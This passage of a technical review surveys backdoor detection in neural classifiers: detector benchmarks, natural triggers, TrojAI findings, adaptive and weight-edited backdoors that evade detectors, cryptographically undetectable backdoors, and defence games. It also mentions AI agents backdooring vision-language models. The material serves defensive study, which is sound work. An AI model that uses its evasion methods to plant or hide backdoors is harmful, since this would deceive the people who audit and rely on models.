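| DFBScanner | 88.3% / 1.5% | 99.0% / 0% | 97.9% / 2.3% |
| HTell | 98.1% / 3.9% | 99.0% / 1.1% | 99.3% / 0% |

BARBIE flagged 59% of all the clean networks. Both papers suggest this happened because the clean networks started from different random weights. If so, BARBIE mistook ordinary variation between clean networks for a backdoor. The two papers give identical figures for BARBIE although their collections of networks differ in size, so they are probably reporting the same measurement.

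The strong results for DFBScanner and HTell depend on calibration. Yu, Fang and colleagues chose DFBScanner's statistics and thresholds by first training 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks with the same architectures, image sets and attacks as in the test. When they calibrated on a random half of the attacks, DFBScanner still detected 88% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and a higher share on the other image sets. But an examiner with a single suspect model would have to train a reference collection first. The false alarm rate was also higher on the full set of 126 clean CIFAR-10 networks (7.1%) than on the smaller sample in the table.

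Most of the backdoored networks were trained on data that was 10% poisoned. In a separate test with patches on CIFAR-10, HTell detected all 48 backdoors at that rate and 43 of 48 at 1%. MM-BD did far worse than in its designers' own tests, which covered only a few types of network, as Yu, Fang and colleagues point out.

Because DFBScanner compares a network with clean ones, it also detected all 120 all-to-all backdoors. But it relies on the backdoor changing the last layer, and an attacker who controls training can copy that layer from a clean network and keep it fixed during training. Against this attack, DFBScanner detected only 11.7% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10.

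The result for an overfitted clean model depends on the reference networks. Long training tends to lengthen the weight vectors. DFBScanner scales its statistics to a common range, so an equal increase in all classes should mostly cancel out, but HTell does no such scaling. Suppose a clean ten-class network gives one class a score 0.6 higher than the others on the random inputs. That class gets a probability of 0.17, just under the threshold of 0.179. If training doubles all the scores without changing any decision, the probability rises to 0.27, and HTell would report a backdoor. Neither paper describes a test on clean networks trained to overfit, although their clean networks covered many architectures and random starting points.

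### Blending an incoming image with others

A company that already uses a classifier may want to check each image as it arrives. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, does this by superimposing other images on it:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of a number of clean images, for example 100.
2. Submit the blends to the classifier and record the probabilities it gives to the classes.
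3. Calculate the entropy of each list of probabilities and take the average.
4. Flag the incoming image if the average is below a threshold, which the examiner sets beforehand using clean images.

A classifier should split its probability between cat and truck when given a blend of the two images. If it gives each class 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the cat image contains a trigger that survives the blending, the classifier may give the target class 99% every time, which puts the entropy below 0.1 nats.

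Like the noise entropy W, STRIP relies on the wide region of the target class around a triggered image. But blending moves the image much farther than faint noise does, and towards real images of other classes. In the three-point backdoor example, blending the triggered image at (−1, a) equally with the clean − image at (−1, 0) gives (−1, a/2), which lies exactly on the decision boundary. If a network gave the trigger only as much weight as it needs to separate the training images, the blended trigger would barely be strong enough to produce the target class. STRIP needs networks that give the trigger more weight than this, as real ones often do.

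When Qi and colleagues used STRIP to search training sets, it found every image with a BadNets patch in CIFAR-10, but only 14% of those with a blended overlay and 4% of those with a warp. STRIP blends each image equally with a second one, which halves the strength of an already faint overlay and hides the slightly shifted edges that make up a warp. STRIP also relies on the trigger working regardless of the rest of the image, and it found 51% of the images when the trigger worked on only one class.

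The threshold sets the false-alarm rate in advance, at about 10% in these tests. STRIP flagged 10.3% of the images in the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set, so a flagged image does not show that the model has a backdoor.

An overfitted clean model is often overconfident. It might give a blend of a cat and a truck 99% for one of the two classes, and the entropy would be as low as for a triggered image. STRIP averages the entropy of the separate blends, so it cannot distinguish a classifier that confidently predicts the same class for every blend from one that confidently predicts a different class for each. W could, because it counts the classes across all the copies. If the examiner sets the threshold on the overconfident model itself, the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, but triggered images become harder to tell from clean ones. If the threshold comes from another model, STRIP may flag most clean images.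 Qi and colleagues' results do not include such a model, so this too is only a prediction.

### Results from independent comparisons

The inventors of a test usually choose the conditions they try it in. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they surveyed had been tried on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most of the papers do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

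Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, using the default settings in the published code. They tried Neural Cleanse and two later detectors on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors caught successful attacks that used BadNets patches or a faint optimised pattern on several types of network, but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18s than on other networks. Because all the models were poisoned, these tests can't measure the false-alarm rate.

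In their results for spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose, even though the method should work better when there is more poison to find. The success rates and accuracies below were measured after the defence and averaged over several attacks and network types. The second column is calculated from the 500 clean images in each class and applies to attacks that relabel images.

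| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

The second column offers a likely explanation. Spectral signatures removes the images farthest from the class average. In the earlier notation, the clean images are at a distance of qD from that average and the poisoned ones at (1 − q)D. When more than half of the class is poisoned, the clean images are farther away, so the method removes them first. More poison also makes the attack stronger, so this may not account for the whole increase. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, each with 5,000 clean images, so at a poisoning rate of 1%, poisoned images make up only 9% of the target class. The method's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence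 that it will work on data with many small classes.

Some defences also severely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy after the defence ranged from 82.4% down to 3.6%. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

The poisoning rate also matters for Anti-Backdoor Learning, which its designers tested mainly with 10% of the training data poisoned. When Qi and colleagues tested it at lower rates on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 95% for five of eleven attacks.

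From 2020, university and company teams submitted detectors to TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, and separate teams tested them on models the designers had not seen. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) divide the main detectors into those that analyse weights and those that search for a trigger. They call trigger search "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. Analysing weights was faster and worked best on smaller models when reference models were available, but on large, complex networks the traces of a backdoor became too small to stand out statistically. They also found that a detector for image classifiers often failed on language models, and that clean models can have natural triggers.

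This ranking reverses the one in the two 2026 papers, where detectors that examine the last layers did far better than Neural Cleanse. The conditions differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Most of the networks in those papers were small or medium-sized image classifiers, and the researchers had calibrated the detectors on hundreds of networks of the same types. TrojAI also included much larger models, up to language models, and its trigger searches were newer than Neural Cleanse. An examiner who can train reference networks like the suspect one has good reason to start with the last layer. Without reference networks, the examiner has little basis for setting the thresholds of DFBScanner and HTell. A trigger search is slower, but it at least produces a pattern that the examiner can look at and try on other images.

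## Clean models that look backdoored

Finding a pattern that sends nearly every image to one class, even when tested on new images, doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Models nobody has attacked can also have such patterns, which are called natural triggers.

Natural triggers exist because a classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, which a classifier can predict when a tennis ball is added to a photograph of something else. In CIFAR-10, deer antlers make classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Hardly any training image shows antlers on a truck, so training does little to stop the network from giving antlers a large weight. Pasting antlers onto a truck raises the "deer" score, and the prediction changes if the increase is larger than the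 lead "truck" had over "deer".

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for natural triggers in 56 models from public collections, 40 of them image classifiers. The search resembles Neural Cleanse but also covers faint overlays, colour filters and other changes to the whole image. In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, it found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, that made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image.

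Every model had at least one natural trigger, and there were 315 in total. That total depends on a generous definition, which accepts any pattern no larger than the trigger of a published attack. One of those attacks replaces half the image with another picture, and its natural counterpart unsurprisingly succeeded 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks. Warps were the exception, because even the best natural ones succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average. A warp that works reliably is therefore better evidence of an attack than a patch that does.

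To find the cause, Tao and colleagues built patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the patterns come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks overfit to low-level features. This would not be overfitting in the usual sense, because the patterns also work on new images.

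The term "natural backdoor" can also mean a planted backdoor whose trigger is an everyday object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public image sets for objects, such as jeans, that appear alongside many other things. They then relabelled images containing these objects with a target class and trained networks on them.

### The TrojAI study of natural vulnerabilities

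The TrojAI test teams asked whether natural weaknesses in clean models cause detectors' false alarms, and which training conditions produce them. Reese and colleagues describe three investigations that used different models.

In one investigation, analysts took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. Over twelve rounds, some of which used text models, they found 126 such models among 1,730 clean ones, or 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds. The analysts left out the other three rounds, where it was lower, and compared the training settings of the remaining misjudged models with those of 10,000 random selections of clean models.

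The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network. This is unexpected, because *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers introduced adversarial training in the third round to suppress natural triggers. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged models came from one of eleven training sets, a collection of grocery reviews. Misjudged models often had unusual final losses, but these were not consistently higher or lower, so they do not point to overfitting. None of these patterns appeared in every round. The analysts tested each setting separately at the 95% level, so about one in twenty would stand out by chance.

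In another investigation, the researchers searched for natural triggers directly, using the traffic-sign classifiers from the eleventh round. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, to make clean and poisoned models misclassify images consistently. Large background patches nearly always worked, because the model treated them as the main sign. Small background patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time.

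Small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted triggers, did better. In some poisoned models they succeeded more than 80% of the time, often because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Where the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of these successful patches led to the same target class as that trigger. When the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, success rates were similar in clean and poisoned models. They concluded that natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, which worked almost every time, and did not appear to distort the programme's detection scores. But the detectors had misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in this round, too few to show whether false alarms were linked to natural triggers.

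The remaining investigation developed a vulnerability score. It compares a model's error rate on images of one class that have some attribute, such as heavy cloud, with its error rate on images of that class that don't:

S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates of the two groups, n and n′ are their numbers of images, and p\* is their combined error rate. Reese and colleagues tried the score on a vision transformer that classified satellite images into about 60 kinds of site with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 and −15.5 for a band of five map zones.

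A score this far from zero means that the difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference may still be small, because the score also depends on the number of images. Error rates of 30% and 40% give a score of −14.8 with 10,000 images in each group and −1.5 with 100. An attacker also cannot paste an hour of the day onto an image. Reese and colleagues imagine a more practical weakness, in which a classifier associates football pitches with schools and somebody builds a pitch on a military base to disguise it.

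They propose checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with high scores, but they did not run this test, so it remains unclear whether false alarms are linked to natural vulnerabilities. A much smaller experiment by Raj and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They flagged a face-recognition network only if a picture of a real object made it identify more than 80% of the test faces as one person, so each of their five false alarms came with a working natural trigger.

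### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. After training, adding a hat to other images pushed the prediction towards "cat". A network would learn the same association from an unaltered dataset that happened to contain many cats in hats. They argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a detector therefore has no grounds for flagging one training set and not the other. Existing defences assume, for instance, that the trigger is small or that poisoned images form their own cluster.

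Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved a formal version of this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). They gave the detector the training set and the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible images is infinite, every such detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite, a detector that works for all combinations needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so such a detector would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images.

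This limit is a worst case over all conceivable data, and real photographs are far from arbitrary. It also disappears if poisoned examples never coincide with possible clean ones. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific situations.

Khaddaj and colleagues add the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin, for the labelled class, on images with a given feature when exactly k other images in the training set have it. The strength of the feature is

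s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps the network with the others. An isolated mislabelled image has no strength in this sense, even if the network memorises it, because it helps with no other image. The method has four steps:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For every image, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from which training images were included. The weights estimate how much each image helps with every other.
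3. Search for groups of images that help one another most, starting from 1,000 random groups for each of several group sizes.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in these groups, remove the top 10%, and retrain.

They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on triggered images, measured against the true class, rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71% on one of the other two.

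A successful attack does not guarantee that the assumption holds. g(k) must rise steeply somewhere between zero and the full number of poisoned images, but not necessarily where the method measures it. In one attack with 5% of the images poisoned, half of them were enough to plant the backdoor. Adding more changed nothing, so the measured strength was almost zero, and the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which an examiner would not know.

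Khaddaj and colleagues tested their method on eight training sets, all of them poisoned. In a clean set, the method would still remove 10% of the images, probably those that share a strong natural feature. The researchers would accept this, since they argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger.

The hat attack keeps the labels correct, but the BadNets attack labels a stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit". An examiner who reasonably assumes that honest labels are mostly right can still tell the yellow square from a natural feature by looking at the images.

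EX-RAY assumes instead that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish the target class from the original one. In one clean ImageNet network, a patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco made the network misclassify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. For such a pair of classes, EX-RAY finds the smallest set of internal features that swaps the predictions when exchanged between images of the two classes. It then does the same for images of hummingbirds with and without the patch. If the two sets overlap enough, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural.

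Liu, Shen and colleagues added this check to ABS, an existing trigger search, and tested it on models from the second TrojAI round. False alarms fell from 218 to 19 among 552 clean models, but the number of backdoors found also fell, from 254 to 198 out of 276. An attacker who builds a trigger from the target class's own features, the case Khaddaj and colleagues consider, would probably evade the check.

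### Telling three causes apart

A detector may flag a model because of a planted trigger, a spurious feature learned from unpoisoned data, or fragile decision boundaries caused by overfitting. The table lists the evidence to expect for each, based on the results so far.

| Evidence | Planted trigger | Spurious feature | Fragile boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern sends most new images to one class | Yes | Often | Rarely |
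| The pattern works on networks trained on separate, trusted data | No | Usually, if those data share the feature | No |
| Labels of training images with the pattern | Often wrong | Correct | No shared pattern |
| Training accuracy far above held-out accuracy | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

The best way to tell a planted trigger from a spurious feature is to try the pattern on a network trained on data the attacker could not have altered. A reference network trained on the same downloaded images as the suspect one may contain the same backdoor. The success rate alone is not enough to tell them apart, since the natural patch in the VGG16 worked on 94% of images. STRIP provides weak evidence. Tao and colleagues found that it missed at least 20% of images with natural patches in 17 of 20 ImageNet networks, so a pattern that survives blending is more likely to be planted. But STRIP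 also misses many planted overlays and warps.

A spurious feature's misleading association with a label also holds in new data from the same source, so ordinary held-out images do not expose it. The examiner needs images that break the association, such as military bases with football pitches. Fragile boundaries, by contrast, do show up on held-out images, and their locations change when the same network is retrained from another random start.

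A planted trigger and a fragile boundary are easiest to confuse when the examiner has few images. A search can then overfit by finding a pattern that happens to push each image across a nearby boundary. In the fourth TrojAI round, the organisers cut the number of clean images supplied from 10–20 to 2–5. In its search for patches, ABS wrongly flagged 355 of 504 clean models, compared with 208 in the round before. Testing the pattern on fresh images should expose most of these accidents. The noise entropy W also helps, because it should be high for an image pushed just across a boundary, but it is low for both natural and planted triggers.

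How a trigger arose does not matter to somebody deciding whether to use a classifier where strangers can put objects in front of the camera. A natural trigger may even be easier to exploit than a planted one. The attacker in Tao and colleagues' study needs only a copy of the clean model and a few images. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) similarly notes that anyone can potentially exploit naturally occurring adversarial examples, while the backdoors it describes work only for someone with a secret key.

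The right response depends on whether the trigger was planted or arose naturally. A planted trigger is a reason to distrust the supplier, and a clean model from elsewhere would solve the problem. Replacing a model that has a natural trigger may not help much, because other models trained on the same public data probably respond to the same pattern. Retraining on more of that data is also unlikely to help, and fine-pruning left natural patches as effective as before.

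Hardening works better. It retrains the network on correctly labeled images that carry newly reconstructed triggers. In one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 91%. Hardening can also remove planted patches, so a user can try it without knowing which kind the network has.

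## Backdoors that leave few or no signs

A detector can also pass a model that has a backdoor. Suppose one suspect model in ten has a backdoor, and a test catches 99% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. A model that passes then has about a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor. But if a fifth of the attackers know the test and can evade it, the chance is about 2.3%. The published detection rate usually doesn't reflect this risk, because researchers measure it on attacks that weren't designed to evade the test.

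### Hiding the cluster in feature space

Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned images and clean images of the target class lie apart in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this for six older attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images. They then built two adaptive attacks, designed with the defence in mind, that remove most of the separation.

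The separation score in the table ranges from 0 (groups mixed) to 1 (groups fully separated). SPECTRE is a later, more sensitive method related to spectral signatures.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Separation score | Poison found by spectral signatures | Poison found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Blended overlay | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8% | 96.4% |
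| Adaptive overlay | 76.5% | 0.11 | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of an unpoisoned network's 92.0%, so held-out images would not have given the adaptive attacks away either.

The attacks still left some traces. When the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned, they could see a difference between the poisoned and clean images in feature space. The attacks were also much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images than with 150. Confusion training still found nearly all the poisoned images in a patch attack of the same kind.

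Qi, Xie and colleagues expect a network poisoned in this way to fit a "much more complicated boundary", because the trigger alone no longer determines the label. If they are right, an attacker who evades clustering may bring the model closer to what the overfitting hypothesis describes, and memorisation scores or loss curvature might then detect signs that they miss in a plain BadNets model. This remains only a possibility, because Qi, Xie and colleagues did not measure the boundary.

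### Narrowing the region where the trigger works

Neural Cleanse and STRIP rely on a different property, which is that a backdoor also responds to rough copies of its trigger. *BELT* introduces a measure of how exact the trigger has to be, called exclusivity:

exclusivity = 1 − (δ_max/δ_b)^(r√N)

Here δ_max is the largest change to the trigger after which it still works, and δ_b is the largest change that the range of pixel values allows. N is the number of pixel values in the trigger, and r is their range. A value of 0% means the trigger still works after the largest possible change, and 100% means only the exact trigger works.

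An ordinary BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 had an exclusivity of 0%. The adaptive version reached 85% when the attacker could alter only the data and 87% when the attacker also controlled the training. The attack success rate was still almost 100%, and clean accuracy was as high as in an unpoisoned network. The networks' average anomaly index under Neural Cleanse was below its detection threshold, and STRIP could no longer separate triggered images from clean ones. A detector trained on thousands of example networks still partly worked, but its AUC fell from 0.96 to about 0.76.

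The exclusivity figures exaggerate the change. In the same experiments, δ_max fell from 7.76 to 6.68 and 6.36, or by 14% and 18%, and the exponent in the formula turns these modest reductions into large percentages. The tolerance may have shrunk more in other directions, since δ_max measures only the most tolerant direction.

These results are relevant to whether a backdoor can work when the classifier's output isn't smooth around triggered images, which Grosse and colleagues left open. When the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images, clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 69.8%, but the more exclusive trigger still worked on 90.5% of images. Noise therefore still affected the classification of triggered images less than that of clean ones.

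The size of the patch helps to explain why STRIP failed although the trigger survived the noise. The patch covers 6 by 6 pixels in three colours, or 108 values, so the noise moves it a distance of only about 0.05 × √108 ≈ 0.5. Blending the image equally with another photograph moves the patch by about 2, if the two images typically differ by 0.4 per value. A backdoor can tolerate the smaller change but not the larger one. This attack succeeded without a trigger that tolerates large changes, but the trigger still tolerated faint noise, so the noise entropy W would probably stay low, although nobody measured it.

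*BELT* also acknowledges that when the attacker can alter only the training data, the poisoned images may remain outliers in feature space. An examiner with the training set could still find them, even if Neural Cleanse detected no backdoor in the finished model.

### Backdoors written into the weights

Memorisation scores and learning order describe how a network treated its training images, so they can expose a backdoor only if training put it there. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors by editing the weights of already trained networks. The attack success rate was at least 96% in nearly every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Such a model has no poisoned images to overfit, so an examiner could check the complete training set, find nothing wrong, and still have a backdoored model.

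The edited networks also differed from poisoned ones in the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In poisoned networks, the curvature was large on both clean and triggered images, so checking it would reveal the backdoor to someone who already knew the trigger. This check failed on the edited networks, where the curvature was between 1.5 and 100 times smaller on triggered images than on clean ones. After five epochs of retraining on clean data, the attack success rate was still between 88% and 100%.

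Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can catch every backdoor of this kind, and compare the task to finding hidden code in a compiled program. They would rather have suppliers prove cryptographically that they trained the network as agreed. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents can backdoor vision-language models by editing their weights, and that an agent auditing only the weights flagged every edited model and no clean one.

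### Undetectable in the cryptographic sense

Hong and colleagues offer an argument by analogy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had a proof, which they published in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). It starts from a definition of what an examiner would have to achieve:

1. An honest trainer follows an agreed procedure and delivers a classifier. A dishonest trainer delivers a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the class of any input by altering the input slightly.
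2. An examiner receives one of the two classifiers and applies a test. The test may be anything that runs in polynomial time, which excludes only computations that become hopelessly long as the problem grows.
3. The backdoor is undetectable if every such test flags the two classifiers equally often, apart from a negligible difference.

If a backdoor is undetectable, a test that wrongly flags 5% of clean classifiers will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, so its result doesn't help tell them apart. Researchers have proved that such backdoors exist in three settings, with each proof assuming that a certain computation is hard.

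| What the examiner sees | Classifiers covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | It is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network |

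The first result uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of the secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and changes its answer if it is. An examiner who tries inputs will practically never find a valid signature, so the classifier seems identical to the one without the backdoor. The proof does not rule out discovering the verification step by reading the weights.

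In the cosine network, the attacker runs the agreed training on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random weights. The weights look random to anyone without the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine unit, which flips the sign of the total score and therefore the class. But anyone who can compare one triggered input with its original learns the key.

If the lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient overfitting check can give noticeably different results for the honest and the backdoored cosine networks. Such a check could be used to tell the special random weights from ordinary ones, and so to solve the lattice problem. This applies to the accuracy gap, noise entropy, curvature and any efficient check invented later, so if the honest network does not appear overfitted, the backdoored one will not either.

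The same reasoning applies to robustness tests. Suppose the honest procedure guaranteed that no small change to an input could alter its class. An attacker could still supply a classifier in which every input has some small change that alters its class, and no efficient test could distinguish the two classifiers.

### Why ordinary poisoning is different

The theorem proves that some backdoors defeat every efficient test, not that all do. It assumes an attacker who controls the finished model or the random numbers used in training, whereas a BadNets attacker only alters images and labels. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the success of spectral signatures as a sign that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable".

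The two results in which the examiner can read the weights also concern unusual networks. Training these networks adjusts only the output weights and leaves the random hidden layer unchanged, while training a ResNet adjusts all its layers. It is not known whether these backdoors would survive further training. The signature backdoor can be made to survive it, because any network can be rebuilt so that it computes the same function and gradient descent never changes it. However, an examiner who tried to retrain such a network would notice that the weights did not change.

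Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why poisoned labels cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. If training on labelled examples teaches a model the rule that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that no efficient learner could learn would be safe from the defender, but the attacker could not install it through training either.

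Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule on new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule depended on whether the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 after being reduced modulo 1,024. On this rule, the attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

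The attacker's models had nevertheless learned the hard rule's training examples, with 82% to 87% accuracy. They had memorised much of the poison but acquired no working backdoor. This result agrees with the estimate that high memorisation scores usually accompany a failed attack, though it comes from text models, not image classifiers.

The result concerns recovering a trigger rule from examples and doesn't cover detecting whether a model has one. Recovery requires representative triggered inputs, each correctly marked as activating the backdoor or not, and someone examining a suspect classifier normally has none. Ordinary poisoning could therefore still go undetected in practice, but because of a lack of examples rather than cryptography.

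### Checking one input at a time

A user who cannot rule out a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of each input, so that nearby inputs get similar outputs. The noise must be large compared with the attacker's change to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change. Too much noise also makes the classifier inaccurate on ordinary inputs.

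Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), ask instead whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a family of ordinary inputs and a clean function f that sorts them into two classes.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the trigger the other class and disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
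4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The choice in step 2 must be random, because an attacker who chose both the trigger and f could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker may choose. This is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of two labels. For straight lines on a sheet of paper, it is three. The defender's best chance of winning is

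max(½, 1 − c·VC·ε)

where c stays between fixed limits. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is far smaller than 1/VC. The more flexible the class, the rarer the altered inputs have to be, which gives spare capacity a role in defence as well as in attack.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new function from random inputs labelled by the suspect function, then compare the two functions' outputs on the input in question. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no altered input, so the defender repeats the process and takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs keep the defender's error to roughly 1.5%. A deep network with millions of weights may have a VC dimension in the millions or more, in which case the guarantee requires impractically large samples.

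This strategy also takes exponential time in general. A fast version exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For logic circuits of polynomial size, no fast defence exists if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide its special treatment of the trigger. Neurons can act as logic gates, as Hong and colleagues note, so under the same assumptions no fast defence works for every kind of neural network.

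Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million reaches a given leaf 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of ending that deep. Suppose the clean and backdoored trees disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. Any input that gives the same results as the trigger along both paths also makes the trees disagree, so the two paths together must contain at least 40 tests. The clean tree's path is almost certainly shorter than 20 tests, so the backdoored tree's path must be longer than 20. The defender can count the tests and reject any input that takes more than 20.

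None of these guarantees applies directly to a stop sign with a yellow sticker, because the trigger in the game is a single input drawn at random from the ordinary ones, while a real attacker designs a pattern and can put it on any image. Still, the decision-tree defence shows that a defender can sometimes inspect how a model reached one answer without learning a second model for comparison. Christiano and colleagues know of few other defences of this kind, and leave open whether a fast one exists for shallow circuits.

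## Judging a suspect classifier step by step

In practice, an examiner has to combine imperfect tests. The following case, including all its readings, is invented. A road-mapping company has bought a classifier for ten kinds of traffic sign from a supplier. The company has the weights and 500 clean images of its own, 50 for each class, but not the training set.

### Questions for the supplier

Before running any tests, the company can ask the supplier for records. In guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests asking where the training data came from and how the supplier ensures nobody has tampered with it. The centre also recommends file formats that cannot contain executable code, because loading some model files runs any code an attacker has hidden in them.

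Many suppliers publish a cryptographic hash of the model file, which is a short code that anyone can compute from the file. If the company's copy gives the same hash, it is the file the supplier published. The hash will also match if the model was backdoored before publication.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and others, recommends that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier who downloaded poisoned images without noticing could sign it honestly.

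The US standards agency, NIST (2026), proposes in a draft outline that organisations apply the same threat analysis and quality metrics to a bought model as to one they built, and not deploy a model that misses them. Each organisation chooses its own metrics, which have to cover more than accuracy on clean images. In October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only this outline on predictive AI, the category that includes classifiers. (The title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.)

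### Five tests in order

The examiner runs the cheapest tests first and leaves those that need a candidate pattern until a search has produced one.

Overfitting checks take minutes and help to describe the model, but a good result would not rule out a backdoor. The model classifies 482 of the 500 images correctly, or 96.4%, while the supplier reports 99.8% on the training images. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The model may be overfitted, or the company's cameras may differ from the supplier's. The weakest class is "speed limit", with 46 of 50 correct. The BadNets attack on traffic signs caused a similar drop in its target class, but with only 50 images, about one class in ten would score this low by chance.

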